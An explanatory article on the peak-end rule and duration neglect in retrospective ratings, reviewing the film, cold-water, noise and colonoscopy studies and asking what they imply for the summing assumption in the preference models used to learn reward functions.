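# The peak-end rule and other biases in how people rate past experiences, and what they mean for learning from ratings

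## Moment-by-moment feelings and overall ratings

The peak-end rule is the claim that people's rating of a past experience is close to the average of how they felt at its most intense moment and at its end. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson and their co-workers developed it in the early 1990s through experiments on unpleasant films, cold water and medical procedures. They also found that the length of an experience has little effect on its rating, a result known as duration neglect. Ratings also depend on what people compare the experience with and what they expected of it.

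These findings matter to machine learning researchers because they train robots, game-playing programs and language models on people's judgements of behaviour. The usual method treats each judgement as if the person had given every step a value and added the values up.

### One dental visit, measured four ways

During a patient's fifteen minutes in a dentist's chair, an assistant asks her every five minutes how uncomfortable she is, on a scale from 0 (no discomfort) to 10 (almost unbearable). She answers 2, then 5, then 8. Each answer is a *moment rating*, a report of how good or bad the experience feels right now. The three answers in order make up the *profile* of the visit. Economists call what a moment rating measures "instant utility", using "utility" in its old sense of pleasure and pain. Much of this vocabulary comes from *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997), which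 also allows profiles based on physiological measurements.

That evening a friend asks the patient how it was, and she gives one answer for the whole visit. This is her *overall rating*, which economists call her "remembered utility". In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) say that people trust such answers almost as much as they trust answers to "Does it hurt?", but doubt that this trust is warranted.

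An analyst calculates *total utility* from the profile by a stated rule, usually by adding up the moments. Nobody feels or reports it. With a continuous record, the sum becomes the area between the curve and the zero line, which is how the economist Francis Edgeworth described the quantity of happiness in 1881. He imagined a perfect instrument that would trace a person's pleasure on a moving surface.

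Moment-by-moment ratings can be added only if the scale meets two conditions. Zero must mean "neither good nor bad", so that ten extra minutes of neutral feeling don't change the total. The step from 2 to 3 must also be as large as the step from 7 to 8. If the ratings only rank the moments, the analyst must first convert them to a scale with equal steps. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman and colleagues derive the summing rule from a few axioms. They present total utility as a standard for evaluating experiences, not as a description of what people do.

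Six months later the patient needs another filling and has to decide whether to go back to the same dentist. Her *choice* is the fourth measure. Economists infer from people's choices how much weight they give an outcome when choosing, and call that weight "decision utility". This can differ from what the person felt. Kahneman and colleagues illustrate the difference with a man who has profound amnesia and owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. An economist who saw only his choices would conclude that the toasters were equally good for him.

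The dental patient has no amnesia, but she also has to choose from her memory of the feelings, so any distortion in her overall rating can affect her next decision. Her choice may also depend on things that a rating of discomfort does not cover, such as the price or the state of her teeth.

### Recalling the moments and combining them

To give an overall rating, the patient has to recall how the moments felt and combine what she recalls into one judgement. Kahneman and colleagues (1993) call these two steps an operation of memory and an act of evaluation. Either step can make the rating depart from her moment-by-moment profile, even when the other works perfectly.

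Suppose she forgets the first five minutes and adds the other ratings correctly. She gets 13 instead of 15 because of an error in recall. Now suppose she remembers all three ratings exactly but considers only the worst and the last. Both are 8, so she rates the visit an 8. She remembers the 2 and the 5, but they don't affect her overall rating because of how she combines the moments.

An overall rating alone does not show which operation was responsible. Researchers can separate the operations by removing memory from the task. They print another person's moment-by-moment ratings on a page and ask subjects to judge the experience as a whole. Liersch and McKenzie (2009), in *Duration neglect by numbers*, point out that the first demonstration of duration neglect took this form. The subjects had every number in front of them, so forgetting cannot explain what they left out of their judgements.

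Two profiles from that demonstration, a 1992 experiment by Varey and Kahneman, show how much an overall rating depends on the rule for combining moments. The first is the dental visit above, 2-5-8. The second, 2-5-8-4, adds five minutes at a discomfort of 4 to the same fifteen minutes, as if the dentist had moved from drilling to polishing. Three rules for combining the moments seem natural.

The discomfort adds up to 2 + 5 + 8 = 15 for the short visit and 2 + 5 + 8 + 4 = 19 for the long one. The long visit is worse by 4, the discomfort of the extra period.

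Averaging gives 15 ÷ 3 = 5 for the short visit and 19 ÷ 4 = 4.75 for the long one. The long visit now comes out slightly better.

The peak-end average is the mean of the highest rating and the last rating. In the short visit, the highest rating is also the last, so the average is (8 + 8) ÷ 2 = 8. In the long visit, it is (8 + 4) ÷ 2 = 6, so the long visit was better by this measure.

Subjects in the 1992 experiment judged the longer series much less aversive. This violates *temporal monotonicity*, the principle that adding unpleasant moments to an experience cannot improve it and adding pleasant ones cannot worsen it. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) treat the principle as logically binding and describe summing over time as an appealingly simple rule that satisfies it.

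The direction of the judgement counts against the sum, but it fits both the peak-end rule and the plain mean, which also "improves" when the dentist adds mild discomfort. We need more profiles to tell these two rules apart. In the table below, the first two rows hold the original pair. The third row changes the last rating from 4 to 6, the fourth reverses the order of the ratings in the short visit, and the fifth stretches the original climb from 2 to 8 over thirty-five minutes.

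| Discomfort profile | Length | Sum | Mean | Peak-end average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-5-8 | 15 min | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| 2-5-8-4 | 20 min | 19 | 4.75 | 6 |
| 2-5-8-6 | 20 min | 21 | 5.25 | 7 |
| 8-5-2 | 15 min | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 2-3-4-5-6-7-8 | 35 min | 35 | 5 | 8 |

In the third row, the mean and the peak-end average change in opposite directions. An extra moment lowers the mean if it is milder than the mean so far, and it lowers the peak-end average if it is milder than the old ending. The added 6 is worse than the old mean of 5 but milder than the old ending of 8. Someone who averages all the moments will therefore rate 2-5-8-6 a little worse than the short visit, while someone who follows the peak-end rule will rate it better.

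Only the peak-end average depends on the order of the ratings. Reversing 2-5-8 to 8-5-2 leaves the sum and the mean unchanged but lowers the peak-end average from 8 to 5, because the visit now ends with less discomfort. Duration affects only the sum, so the thirty-five-minute visit has more than twice the total discomfort of the fifteen-minute one but the same mean and peak-end average. Evidence that people neglect duration therefore doesn't by itself show that they attend to peaks and ends, since they could be using the mean.

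The rules predict which of two visits a person will call worse and how closely her ratings of many visits will follow each of the three numbers. These predictions concern order and relative size, not exact ratings, so a rule can give a value of 15 even though the patient's scale stops at 10.

### Rewards, returns and preference models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts step by step and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a number called the *reward*. A reward function, written r(s, a), gives the reward for every combination of state s and action a. In a task where only speed matters, the designer might set the reward at −1 for every step until the agent reaches its goal. For many tasks, no one knows how to write such a function. *Deep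 Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run of steps, and the agent tries to maximise it. Many algorithms discount later rewards, shrinking them by a constant factor per step; without discounting, every step counts equally. A *segment* is a few steps of the agent's behaviour, cut from a longer run, that researchers show to a person to judge. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the sum of the rewards within a segment its partial return. In the task with −1 per step, a two-step segment that stops short of the goal has a partial return of −2, whether the agent was walking towards the goal or away from it.

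A *preference model* is an assumed formula that turns the values of two segments into the probability that a person prefers one of them. Researchers need one to learn a reward function from people instead of writing it by hand. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractors picked the better clip, called the two equal, or declined to compare them. A neural network estimated a reward for every step, the preference model converted these rewards into predicted choices, and training adjusted the network to make the predictions fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible. Meanwhile, the agent learned to maximise the estimated rewards.

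The standard preference model, for two segments A and B, is

P(person prefers A to B) = logistic( R(A) − R(B) )

where R(A) = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(sₙ, aₙ) is the sum of the rewards over the n steps of segment A, R(B) is the same sum for segment B, and logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The logistic function turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Equal sums give a probability of 0.5. If A is ahead by 1 the probability is about 0.73, and if A is ahead by 4 it is about 0.98. The form goes back to a model for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Chess players know a relative of it from the Elo system, in which the difference between two players' points gives the probability that one of them beats the other.

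The formula is still the usual one. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) notes that most of the literature on learning from preferences has assumed it, though the paper uses a different model for its own algorithm. Work on language models also uses the formula, with the total reward of a full trajectory in place of the sum over a short segment.

If each discomfort rating in the dental profiles counts as a negative reward, 2-5-8 and 8-5-2 both sum to −15. The formula therefore gives even odds between them, although one visit ends at its worst and the other at its mildest. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, without discounting, the formula can be read as a model of a person who does not care when things happen within the clip. The longer visit, 2-5-8-4, sums to −19, so the formula gives a probability of 0.98 that a person prefers 2-5-8. The exact figure depends on the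 units. Dividing every rating by ten lowers it to about 0.60, but no change of units can bring it below one half.

A reward resembles a moment rating, and a return resembles total utility computed as a sum. But the contractors were judging how well an agent did its task, so the rewards represent the merit of its steps, not what the contractors felt. Also, a psychologist who has collected moment ratings can check whether a proposed rule for combining them predicts the overall rating. In preference learning, the researcher has only judgements of whole segments, so they assume the rule and use it to infer the value of each step.

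The formula contains two separate assumptions. The first is the logistic function, which describes how consistently people choose the segment they value more. Researchers can replace it with another curve without changing the rest of the formula. For example, *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) uses the normal distribution instead and keeps the sum. The second is the *summing assumption*, which is that a person judges a segment by assessing each step independently and then adding up the results accurately, with equal weight on every step.

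## The peak-end rule and the neglect of duration

The summing assumption puts equal weight on every moment. Under the peak-end rule, only two moments count:

predicted overall rating = (peak + end) / 2

The peak is the worst moment of a painful experience and the best moment of a pleasant one. The end is the rating at or near the finish. Researchers have used the average rating over the last ten seconds of a film clip, for example, or the last three minutes of a medical procedure.

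To test the formula, researchers check whether experiences with a higher peak-end average also get a higher overall rating. They report the result as a correlation, which is 0 if the two numbers have no linear relation and 1 if they rise together along a straight line. Its square is the share of the variance in overall ratings that the formula accounts for.

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, define duration neglect as little or no independent effect of duration on people's evaluations of past experiences. This means that length makes little further difference to the overall rating once the researcher has accounted for how people felt from moment to moment. Length can still affect the rating through those feelings. For example, a film of an operation may become harder to watch as it goes on, so that viewers of a long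 version feel worse by the end and give it a worse overall rating.

A person can favour the peak and the end of an experience and still count its duration. The reverse is also possible, since someone who uses the plain mean neglects duration without favouring either moment. Suppose a dental patient scores a visit by taking the peak-end average of her pain ratings and adding 0.1 for every minute in the chair. A fifteen-minute visit with ratings of 2, 5 and 8 scores 8 + 1.5 = 9.5. If the same climb from 2 to 8 takes thirty-five minutes, the score is 8 + 3.5 = 11.5, so she rates the longer visit as worse. Fredrickson (2002) describes the neglect of duration as a consequence of the peak-end rule, which is correct only if the judgement depends on nothing besides the peak and the end.

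The same patient can even violate temporal monotonicity while counting every minute. Her score for 2-5-8-4 is 6 + 2 = 8, which is better than 9.5 for 2-5-8, so she prefers the longer visit. The milder ending takes 2 points off the peak-end average, and the five extra minutes add only half a point. She would switch to the shorter visit only if each minute added more than 0.4 to her score. A preference for the longer of two painful episodes therefore does not by itself show that people neglect duration. Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein made this point in an article criticising the early experiments. They and Kahneman then wrote *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"* (2000) to set out where they agreed and disagreed, and all three accepted the point.

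### A moment that stands for the whole

In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman and colleagues suggest that both patterns arise because people construct a representative moment of an experience and evaluate that instead of the whole. They compare this moment to a collage that doesn't match any single instant but prominently features the worst moment and the last one. People then report their emotional response to the collage as their overall rating. Since a collage has no length, duration doesn't affect the rating, even if the person knows how long the experience lasted.

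Fredrickson and Kahneman describe the contrast using films and photographs, a comparison they borrow from Milan Kundera's novel *Immortality*. If people replayed an experience like a film, each incident would count according to how long it lasted, and their overall rating would be something like a sum. If they recall only a few snapshots, their rating is more likely to be an average of those snapshots.

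Kahneman sees a similar neglect in other judgements. People who estimate a probability tend to give too little weight to base rates, and people who put a value on preventing an ecological disaster give little weight to how many animals would die. He argues that in each case they evaluate a typical example and overlook the quantity. Ariely and Loewenstein find the analogy intriguing but want more research before they accept that one mechanism underlies such different findings. A 1954 experiment by Mowrer and Solomon found a parallel in rats, whose fear after repeated electric shocks depended on how strong the shocks were and not on how long they lasted.

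If the idea is right, people should be able to say how long an experience lasted but give its length little weight when they rate it. Several of the experiments below collected ratings and also tested whether people knew how long the experience lasted.

### Judged profiles and short films

In Varey and Kahneman's experiment with printed profiles, the ratings supposedly came from someone listening to loud drilling, for example, or standing in an uncomfortable position. The episodes lasted between 15 and 35 minutes and differed in how intense the discomfort was and whether it rose or fell. Fredrickson and Kahneman report a later reanalysis in which the peak and the end, weighted equally, accounted for 94% of the variance in the subjects' judgements. Duration accounted for another 3%, a statistically significant but very small effect.

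A figure of 94% is very high for a psychological experiment, but the subjects had only three to seven numbers to combine and no other information. The result does not show whether people treat their own feelings in the same way.

Fredrickson and Kahneman showed 32 students a series of film clips. Six of the test clips were pleasant, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and six were unpleasant, such as a medical film of an amputation. None had a plot, so the experimenters could cut a clip to about a third of its length without changing what it was about. The short and long versions averaged 36.5 and 110.5 seconds for the pleasant clips, and 28.8 and 84.2 seconds for the unpleasant ones. Each student saw half of the clips in the short version and half in the long one.

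While watching, the students moved a knob that lit up to seven green lights for good feelings or up to seven red lights for bad ones. After each clip they marked a 100-millimetre line to show how much pleasure or discomfort they had experienced overall. For each student, the researchers correlated the overall ratings of six clips with various features of the moment ratings. The table gives the average correlations across students.

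| Predictor of the overall rating | Pleasant clips | Unpleasant clips |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| End | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Peak and end together | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Duration | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Duration, allowing for peak and end | 0.06 | −0.02 |

The unpleasant clips show why the definition of duration neglect needs the word "independent". Students gave the long versions an average discomfort of 65 out of 100 and the short versions 55, but they had also felt worse while watching the long ones, with an average rating at the end of −4.0 compared with −3.0. After the researchers allowed for the peak and the end, the correlation between discomfort ratings and duration fell from 0.25 to about zero.

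Fredrickson and Kahneman advise caution about that last figure. A correlation across six clips is a crude measure, even when averaged over many students. A longer clip also gives viewers more time to reach an extreme rating, so the peak already includes some of the effect of duration. The researchers put more trust in the overall pattern, in which length had small and inconsistent effects on the ratings of pleasant clips and, for unpleasant clips, affected the overall ratings less than the moment ratings.

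The unpleasant clips do not show that endings matter. The students' feelings got steadily worse during these clips, so the worst moment was usually close to the last one, and the peak and end ratings had a correlation of 0.91. The end rating therefore added nothing to what the researchers could predict from the peak. In the pleasant clips, where feelings sometimes faded, the peak and the end each contributed separately.

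Ratings of two pleasant clips also went against temporal monotonicity. Viewers rated the long version of a clip of a puppy playing with a flower 30 out of 100, while a separate group rated the short version 34. For a clip of waves breaking on a beach, the long version got 45 and the short version 51. The extra seconds were mostly pleasant, since the average moment rating stayed positive throughout the waves clip and almost to the end of the puppy clip. With only sixteen students for each version, differences this small are weak evidence by themselves.

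The students had noticed the difference in length. On average, they estimated that the long versions were twice as long as the short ones, when in fact they were about three times as long.

In a second study, another 96 students watched the same clips without giving moment ratings and then ranked them. The experimenters told them that the rankings would help to put together a videotape for future subjects, and that the unpleasant tape should be as mild as possible. Half of the students knew about the ranking task before they saw the clips. In this group the correlation between the length of an unpleasant clip and its rank was 0.24, almost the same as in the first study. In the group that ranked the clips from memory it was 0.12. For pleasant clips the correlation was close to zero in the group that knew about the task and 0.11 in the group that ranked from memory.

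Both groups ranked the long versions of the unpleasant clips as slightly but significantly worse, perhaps because viewers' feelings worsened over time. *Back to Bentham?* therefore overstated the result when it later summarised these rankings as entirely unaffected by duration.

Ariely and Loewenstein have a different objection to the ranking study. The students may have thought the researchers would decide how much of each clip to use, in which case it was sensible to rank the clips by average unpleasantness and ignore their length. Kahneman replies in the joint comment that this is a strained reading of the instructions, since the students did not know that the clips existed in more than one version.

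### Cold water and loud sounds

In a 1993 cold-water experiment, Kahneman and colleagues tested whether people would choose more pain over less for themselves. They recruited 32 male students and told them that they would put a hand in cold water three times. In the short trial, a student kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while a concealed pump warmed the water by about one degree, which still left it unpleasantly cold. Half of the students did the short trial first and half the long one, with seven minutes in between.

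During each trial the students turned a dial to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds the average was 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one, so the shared part of the two trials felt the same. Over the next 30 seconds of the long trial, the average fell by 2.65 points.

The experimenter then asked each student which of the two trials he wanted to repeat as his third. Of the 32 students, 22 (69%) picked the long trial, even though it contained all the pain of the short one and more.

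Twenty-one of the 32 students recorded a drop in discomfort of at least two points as the water warmed in the long trial, from 8.5 to 4.4 on average. If we take the reading at 60 seconds as the peak, their peak-end average was about 8.5 for the short trial and 6.5 for the long one. Seventeen of them chose to repeat the long trial. The other eleven students felt little or no relief, so their peak-end averages for the two trials were nearly equal, and five of them chose the long trial. The peak-end rule predicts this difference between the groups. A general liking for long trials, or a wish to seem tough, would not explain why the preference depended on relief.

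The students' answers to other questions fit the idea of a representative moment. They rated the long trial as causing less discomfort overall, and this comparison correlated with their choices at 0.80, while their judgement of which trial had lasted longer correlated at only 0.16. Seventeen of the 32 knew the long trial was longer, nine noticed no difference and six thought it was shorter. After comparing the durations, one student muttered that his choice didn't seem to make much sense.

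Reporting discomfort at every moment might have drawn subjects' attention to the worst and final moments, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 37 new subjects and no dial. Of these, 24 chose the long trial. Across both experiments, 46 of 69 subjects, or two-thirds, chose it.

*Back to Bentham?* also considers other explanations for this choice. Nobody described the last half-minute as pleasant, and all the subjects pulled their hands out as soon as they could. Their relief was stronger after the short trial, so they did not choose the long one for its after-effects. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that the subjects chose the trial whose memory they disliked less. They call the choice a mistake, but whether it was one depends on what the subjects were trying to achieve.

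Charles Schreiber and Kahneman found the same preference with unpleasant noise. Their subjects heard two sounds and said which one they would rather hear again. In one pair, the short sound lasted ten seconds at 78 decibels, and the long sound was the same ten seconds followed by four quieter seconds at 66 decibels. Subjects significantly preferred to repeat the long sound in pairs of this kind. Each subject made ten choices, five of them between a long and a short sound, and the preference did not change with practice. Forgetting is a less likely explanation here than in the cold-water study, because the sounds were played one right after the other, while the cold-water trials were seven minutes apart.

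The sound experiments illustrate why the two claims need separate tests. In their full report, published in 2000, Schreiber and Kahneman also described experiments in which each subject rated many sounds that varied systematically in length and loudness. Duration significantly affected these ratings. So research with the same kind of stimulus found both a preference for a longer sound with a milder ending and clear evidence that listeners can take length into account.

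### Colonoscopies

A colonoscopy is an examination of the large bowel with a flexible tube. In the 1990s many patients were awake for it and found it painful, and some examinations took much longer than others. This made it a natural test of duration neglect outside the laboratory.

Donald Redelmeier, a physician in Toronto, and Kahneman published the first study in 1996. Patients reported their pain every 60 seconds and afterwards rated the "total amount of pain experienced" on a 10-point scale. The examinations lasted from 4 minutes to more than an hour, with an average of 23 minutes. The patients' overall ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the peak-end average and 0.03 with duration. *Back to Bentham?* describes two patients from the study. Patient A, whose pain was much higher at the end, gave the worse overall rating, although most people who look at the two pain records think that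 patient B had the worse time.

To guard against the possibility that the constant questions had affected the result, Redelmeier and Kahneman had an observer estimate the pain of 53 patients every minute. These patients gave no moment ratings. The peak-end average of the observer's estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' later ratings. The doctors who did the examinations also neglected duration. When the researchers asked them whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic, their answers correlated at only 0.05 with how long the examination had taken.

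A correlation of 0.67 accounts for about 45% of the variance, less than half the figure for the printed profiles. Some drop is expected because the 1996 study compares different people, who may use the scales differently, and whose memories and worries can affect their ratings along with their pain.

The near-zero result for duration has provoked more argument. Only 17% of the patients received no drugs, and some had a sedative that, according to Ariely and Loewenstein, disturbs the sense of time. They think this made the study a poor test of whether people remember how long something lasted. Kahneman answers in the joint comment that the average peak was 7.7 out of 10, so the drugs had not removed the pain, and that a question every 60 seconds made it hard to lose track of time. He adds that duration also had no effect in the small group without any anaesthetic, or on the judgements of the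 doctors, who were wide awake. Ariely and Loewenstein counter that the doctors would have taken the drugs' effects on their patients into account.

The 1996 study has another limitation: the researchers did not assign patients to a mild or a painful ending. Patients whose examination ended painfully may have differed from the rest in other ways, and a correlation cannot rule that out.

*Memories of colonoscopy*, by Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), reported a randomised trial that enrolled 682 patients between November 1994 and December 1995. Of these, 345 had the usual procedure and 337 had an extended one, at the end of which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable but usually less painful than what had come before. The doctors opened the envelope with the assignment only when the instrument had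 gone in as far as it would go, so knowing the assignment could not influence the earlier stages. The patients never learned which group they were in, and the staff stayed in their places and behaved as usual.

The patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 every minute. When the sedation had worn off, they marked the total discomfort on a 10-centimetre line and ranked the colonoscopy among eight unpleasant experiences, such as two days in bed with flu. The researchers then used the Ontario health ministry's billing records to find out who came back for another colonoscopy over a median follow-up of 5.3 years.

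| Measure | Usual procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Peak pain | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Average pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Final pain (last three minutes) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Duration | 26.8 min | 27.6 min |
| Overall rating of discomfort | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Rank among eight experiences (8 = worst) | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

As the researchers intended, the extension lowered final pain and left peak pain practically the same. Patients in the extended group rated the procedure half a point better overall on a ten-point scale and also ranked it better. Of these patients, 8.3% ranked it as the worst of the eight experiences, against 14% of the other group. Because patients were randomly assigned, with more than 300 in each group, these differences are hard to attribute to anything but the ending.

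The results for later behaviour are much less certain. The difference between 53% and 48% could easily be due to chance. It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for previous colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and abnormal findings. The adjusted odds of returning were 41% higher in the extended group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 96%. The effect was concentrated among patients who had few of the usual reasons to return, of whom 43% came back after the extended procedure and 32% after the standard one. Redelmeier and colleagues had identified those reasons from the same data, so this comparison needs confirmation from another trial. They also point out that not every patient needed another colonoscopy.

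There is some evidence that patients acted on their memory of the procedure. Of those who ranked it as the worst of the eight experiences, 45% returned, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the best. No measure of pain during the procedure significantly predicted who would return.

The trial is strong evidence that a milder ending improves the overall rating, but weak evidence about duration. The extended group's procedures were less than a minute longer on average, a difference well within chance. Multiplying average pain by average duration gives about 97 for the extended procedure and 99 for the usual one. The extra time must have added some discomfort for each patient who had it, but the records do not show that the extended group had more pain in total. These results don't quite support the common description of the trial as proof that patients prefer more pain to less.

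The correlations across all 682 patients are more informative about duration. The table shows how strongly the overall rating correlated with each feature of the pain record.

| Feature of the pain record | Correlation with overall rating |
|---|---|
| Average pain | 0.56 |
| Peak pain | 0.44 |
| Pain in the middle three minutes | 0.40 |
| Final pain | 0.33 |
| Pain in the first three minutes | 0.32 |
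| Duration | 0.10 |

Duration accounts for about 1% of the variance in the overall ratings, which confirms the 1996 result in a much larger group. The rest of the table is less favourable to the peak-end rule. The final minutes predicted the rating no better than the first minutes did, and the best single predictor was the plain average of all the moments. Redelmeier and colleagues do not give a figure for the peak and the end combined, so the table cannot show whether that combination predicts ratings better than the average does. However, *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (2022), a meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes, found that the average does about as well as the peak and the end.

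### Why people pick the shorter episode when they compare profiles

People stop choosing the longer episode when they see both profiles together. Kahneman and colleagues mention unpublished experiments in which they described a long and a short trial to subjects and asked them to choose. Almost everyone chose the short one. But when subjects judge a series of such profiles one at a time, most follow the peak-end rule and rate the longer one better.

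The two tasks require different operations. Someone who sees 2-5-8 and 2-5-8-4 side by side can ignore the first fifteen minutes, which are identical. She then has to choose only between five minutes at a discomfort of 4 and no discomfort. That choice is easy, and she can make it without working out how bad either visit was as a whole.

Someone who judges the visits separately has to give each one a value before she can compare them. The 8 dominates her impression of 2-5-8, but in her impression of 2-5-8-4 the final 4 softens the 8, so the second visit seems milder. She doesn't notice that the second visit contains the first, because her impressions no longer include the individual minutes.

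The subjects in the cold-water experiment were in this position because they had gone through the trials at different times, with different hands, and nobody had told them that the first 60 seconds were the same. They quickly chose the trial whose memory they disliked less. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that any of them would have kept their hand in the slowly warming water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. They would then have been directly comparing 30 more seconds of pain with none.

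On this account, people neglect duration because nothing draws their attention to it. Kahneman and his critics agree on that much. In their joint comment, they expect people to take full account of length when it is explicit, as in a choice between a five-day cruise in first class and a two-week cruise in tourist class. They also agree that length may be what people remember about some experiences, such as labour pain or a daily commute, and that the wording of a question can imply that people should leave duration out. If a friend asks how painful your colonoscopy was, it is proper to describe the worst moment without mentioning that the procedure took forty minutes.

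Ariely and Loewenstein disagree with Kahneman about how often duration goes unnoticed in ordinary life. In their experiments, each participant went through many painful sequences that differed in length, intensity and direction. When participants were asked how much money they would want to endure a sequence again, duration had a robust effect on their answers, even though they considered one sequence at a time. Kahneman objects that this design almost guarantees such a result, because a participant who meets sequences of many different lengths realises that length is supposed to matter. He argues that most events in life come one at a time, and that people store an evaluation of each without any such reminder. Ariely and Loewenstein think everyday decisions are more like their experiments, because people repeatedly choose between routes home, or between cooking and ordering a meal, and know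 from experience how long each option takes.

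## Whether the peak-end rule predicts better than a plain average

Duration neglect is consistent with both a plain average and the peak-end rule, so researchers have to test which predicts overall ratings better. This is difficult because the peak, the end and the average rise and fall together in most natural experiences.

Suppose five dental patients each rate their discomfort four times. Afterwards, each rates the whole visit by calculating the exact mean of her four ratings, giving no special weight to the peak or the end.

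| Patient | Discomfort profile | Mean (= overall rating) | Peak-end average | Lowest rating | First rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1-3-2-2 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3-4-3-2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3-5-5-3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 3-6-6-5 | 5 | 5.5 | 3 | 3 |
| E | 6-7-6-5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

The patients' ratings have a correlation of 0.99 with the peak-end average, although none of the patients used the peak-end rule. That is higher than the correlation with the lowest rating (0.96) or the first rating (0.88). A researcher who didn't know how the patients arrived at their ratings would see what looks like strong support for the rule.

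In *Peak-End rule versus average utility*, Cojuharenco and Ryvkin identify two conditions that make the peak-end rule and the plain average rank experiences alike. First, people differ in how they perceive the same stimulus. Patient E finds nearly everything about the dentist worse than patient A does, so her peak, end and mean are all higher. Second, impressions persist. Discomfort rarely jumps from 1 to 8 and back, so a high peak usually has high ratings around it, which raise the mean. Using data from earlier research, they confirmed that the two measures are closely associated. Someone who compares experiences by their peaks and ends can therefore still prefer the ones that were better on average. In the table, both rules put the five visits in the same order.

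The peak-end average also overlaps somewhat with the plain average, because both include the peak and end ratings. Those two are half of the ratings in the plain average when there are four, and 2% when there are a hundred.

### Profiles that separate the rules

To tell the rules apart, a researcher needs visits in which the mean changes while the peak-end average stays the same, and the reverse. Four profiles are enough for a simple test.

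| Discomfort profile | Mean | Peak-end average |
|---|---|---|
| 2-8-2-2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 7-8-7-2 | 6 | 5 |
| 1-2-3-8 | 3.5 | 8 |
| 4-6-6-8 | 6 | 8 |

The two measures are uncorrelated in this set. Someone who averages will give 2-8-2-2 and 1-2-3-8 the same rating, while someone who follows the peak-end rule will rate the second much worse. All four visits peak at 8, so the set tests only the weight of the ending. Testing the weight of the peak would require more profiles.

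Few real visits to the dentist look like 1-2-3-8. When researchers study natural experiences, they have to separate the rules statistically instead, by estimating three weights:

overall rating = constant + a × mean + b × peak + c × end

If a person simply averages, b and c are zero, and if they follow the peak-end rule exactly, a is zero and b equals c. The estimates come from comparing people whose experiences had similar means but different peaks or endings. When the three measures are strongly correlated, there are few such people, so the estimates are imprecise and a small study can easily miss a real effect.

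Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) report in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* that most earlier studies of everyday well-being had fewer than 80 participants, and that some studies that reported large effects of the peak and the end had not accounted for the mean.

### What the pooled correlations show

In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, the psychologist Balca Alaybek and her colleagues found a pooled correlation of 0.581 between the peak-end measure and overall ratings, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.487 to 0.661. The peak and the end therefore account for about a third of the variance in ratings. The overall average did about as well. The peak-end measure correlated more strongly with ratings than did the first moment, the least intense moment, the trend over the experience or the variability of the moments. Duration had essentially no effect.

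Pooling 174 effect sizes makes the estimate more precise, but the overlap between the measures still affects every correlation in the pool. The five invented patients show that the peak-end average can predict better than the first and lowest ratings even when everyone uses the mean. The meta-analysis therefore supports the peak-end rule mainly as a method of prediction, and is weaker evidence about how people form their judgements. A researcher who knows only how an experience felt at its peak and end can predict the overall rating about as well as one who has the average of the full record.

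Alaybek and colleagues also report that the effect held across every condition they examined. Studies that estimate separate weights for the mean, the peak and the end have produced less consistent results.

### Four weeks of happiness

Scharbert and colleagues analysed four samples from Germany and Poland, with 1,889 participants and 131,575 moment ratings. For four weeks, participants rated their happiness from 1 to 6 in a short survey sent four or five times a day. In two samples the question was about the present moment, and in the other two it was about the latest activity or conversation within the past hour.

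At the end, everyone responded to the statement "In general, I feel happy". Participants in three of the samples also answered a second, randomly assigned question about either how happy they had felt over the past four weeks or what they thought their average response to the surveys had been.

The researchers took each person's highest single rating as the peak and the last rating as the end. The peak's correlation with the mean was 0.57, and the end's was 0.63. The table shows the weights when the peak, end and mean are used together to predict the overall ratings. The weights are standardised, so a weight of 0.13 for the peak means that, among people with the same mean and end, a peak one standard deviation higher goes with an overall rating 0.13 standard deviations higher.

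| Question | Mean | Peak | End | Variance explained by the mean alone | With peak and end added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy in general (1,889 people) | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 45.7% | 48.1% |
| Happy over the past four weeks (411) | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 34.2% | 34.9% |
| Estimate of own average response (374) | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 54.9% | 55.1% |

For the general question, the peak and the end both had clear effects, but the mean had almost four times the weight of either. For the question about the past four weeks, the effect of the end was barely statistically significant, and the effect of the peak was not significant. Neither the peak nor the end had a detectable effect when people estimated their own average.

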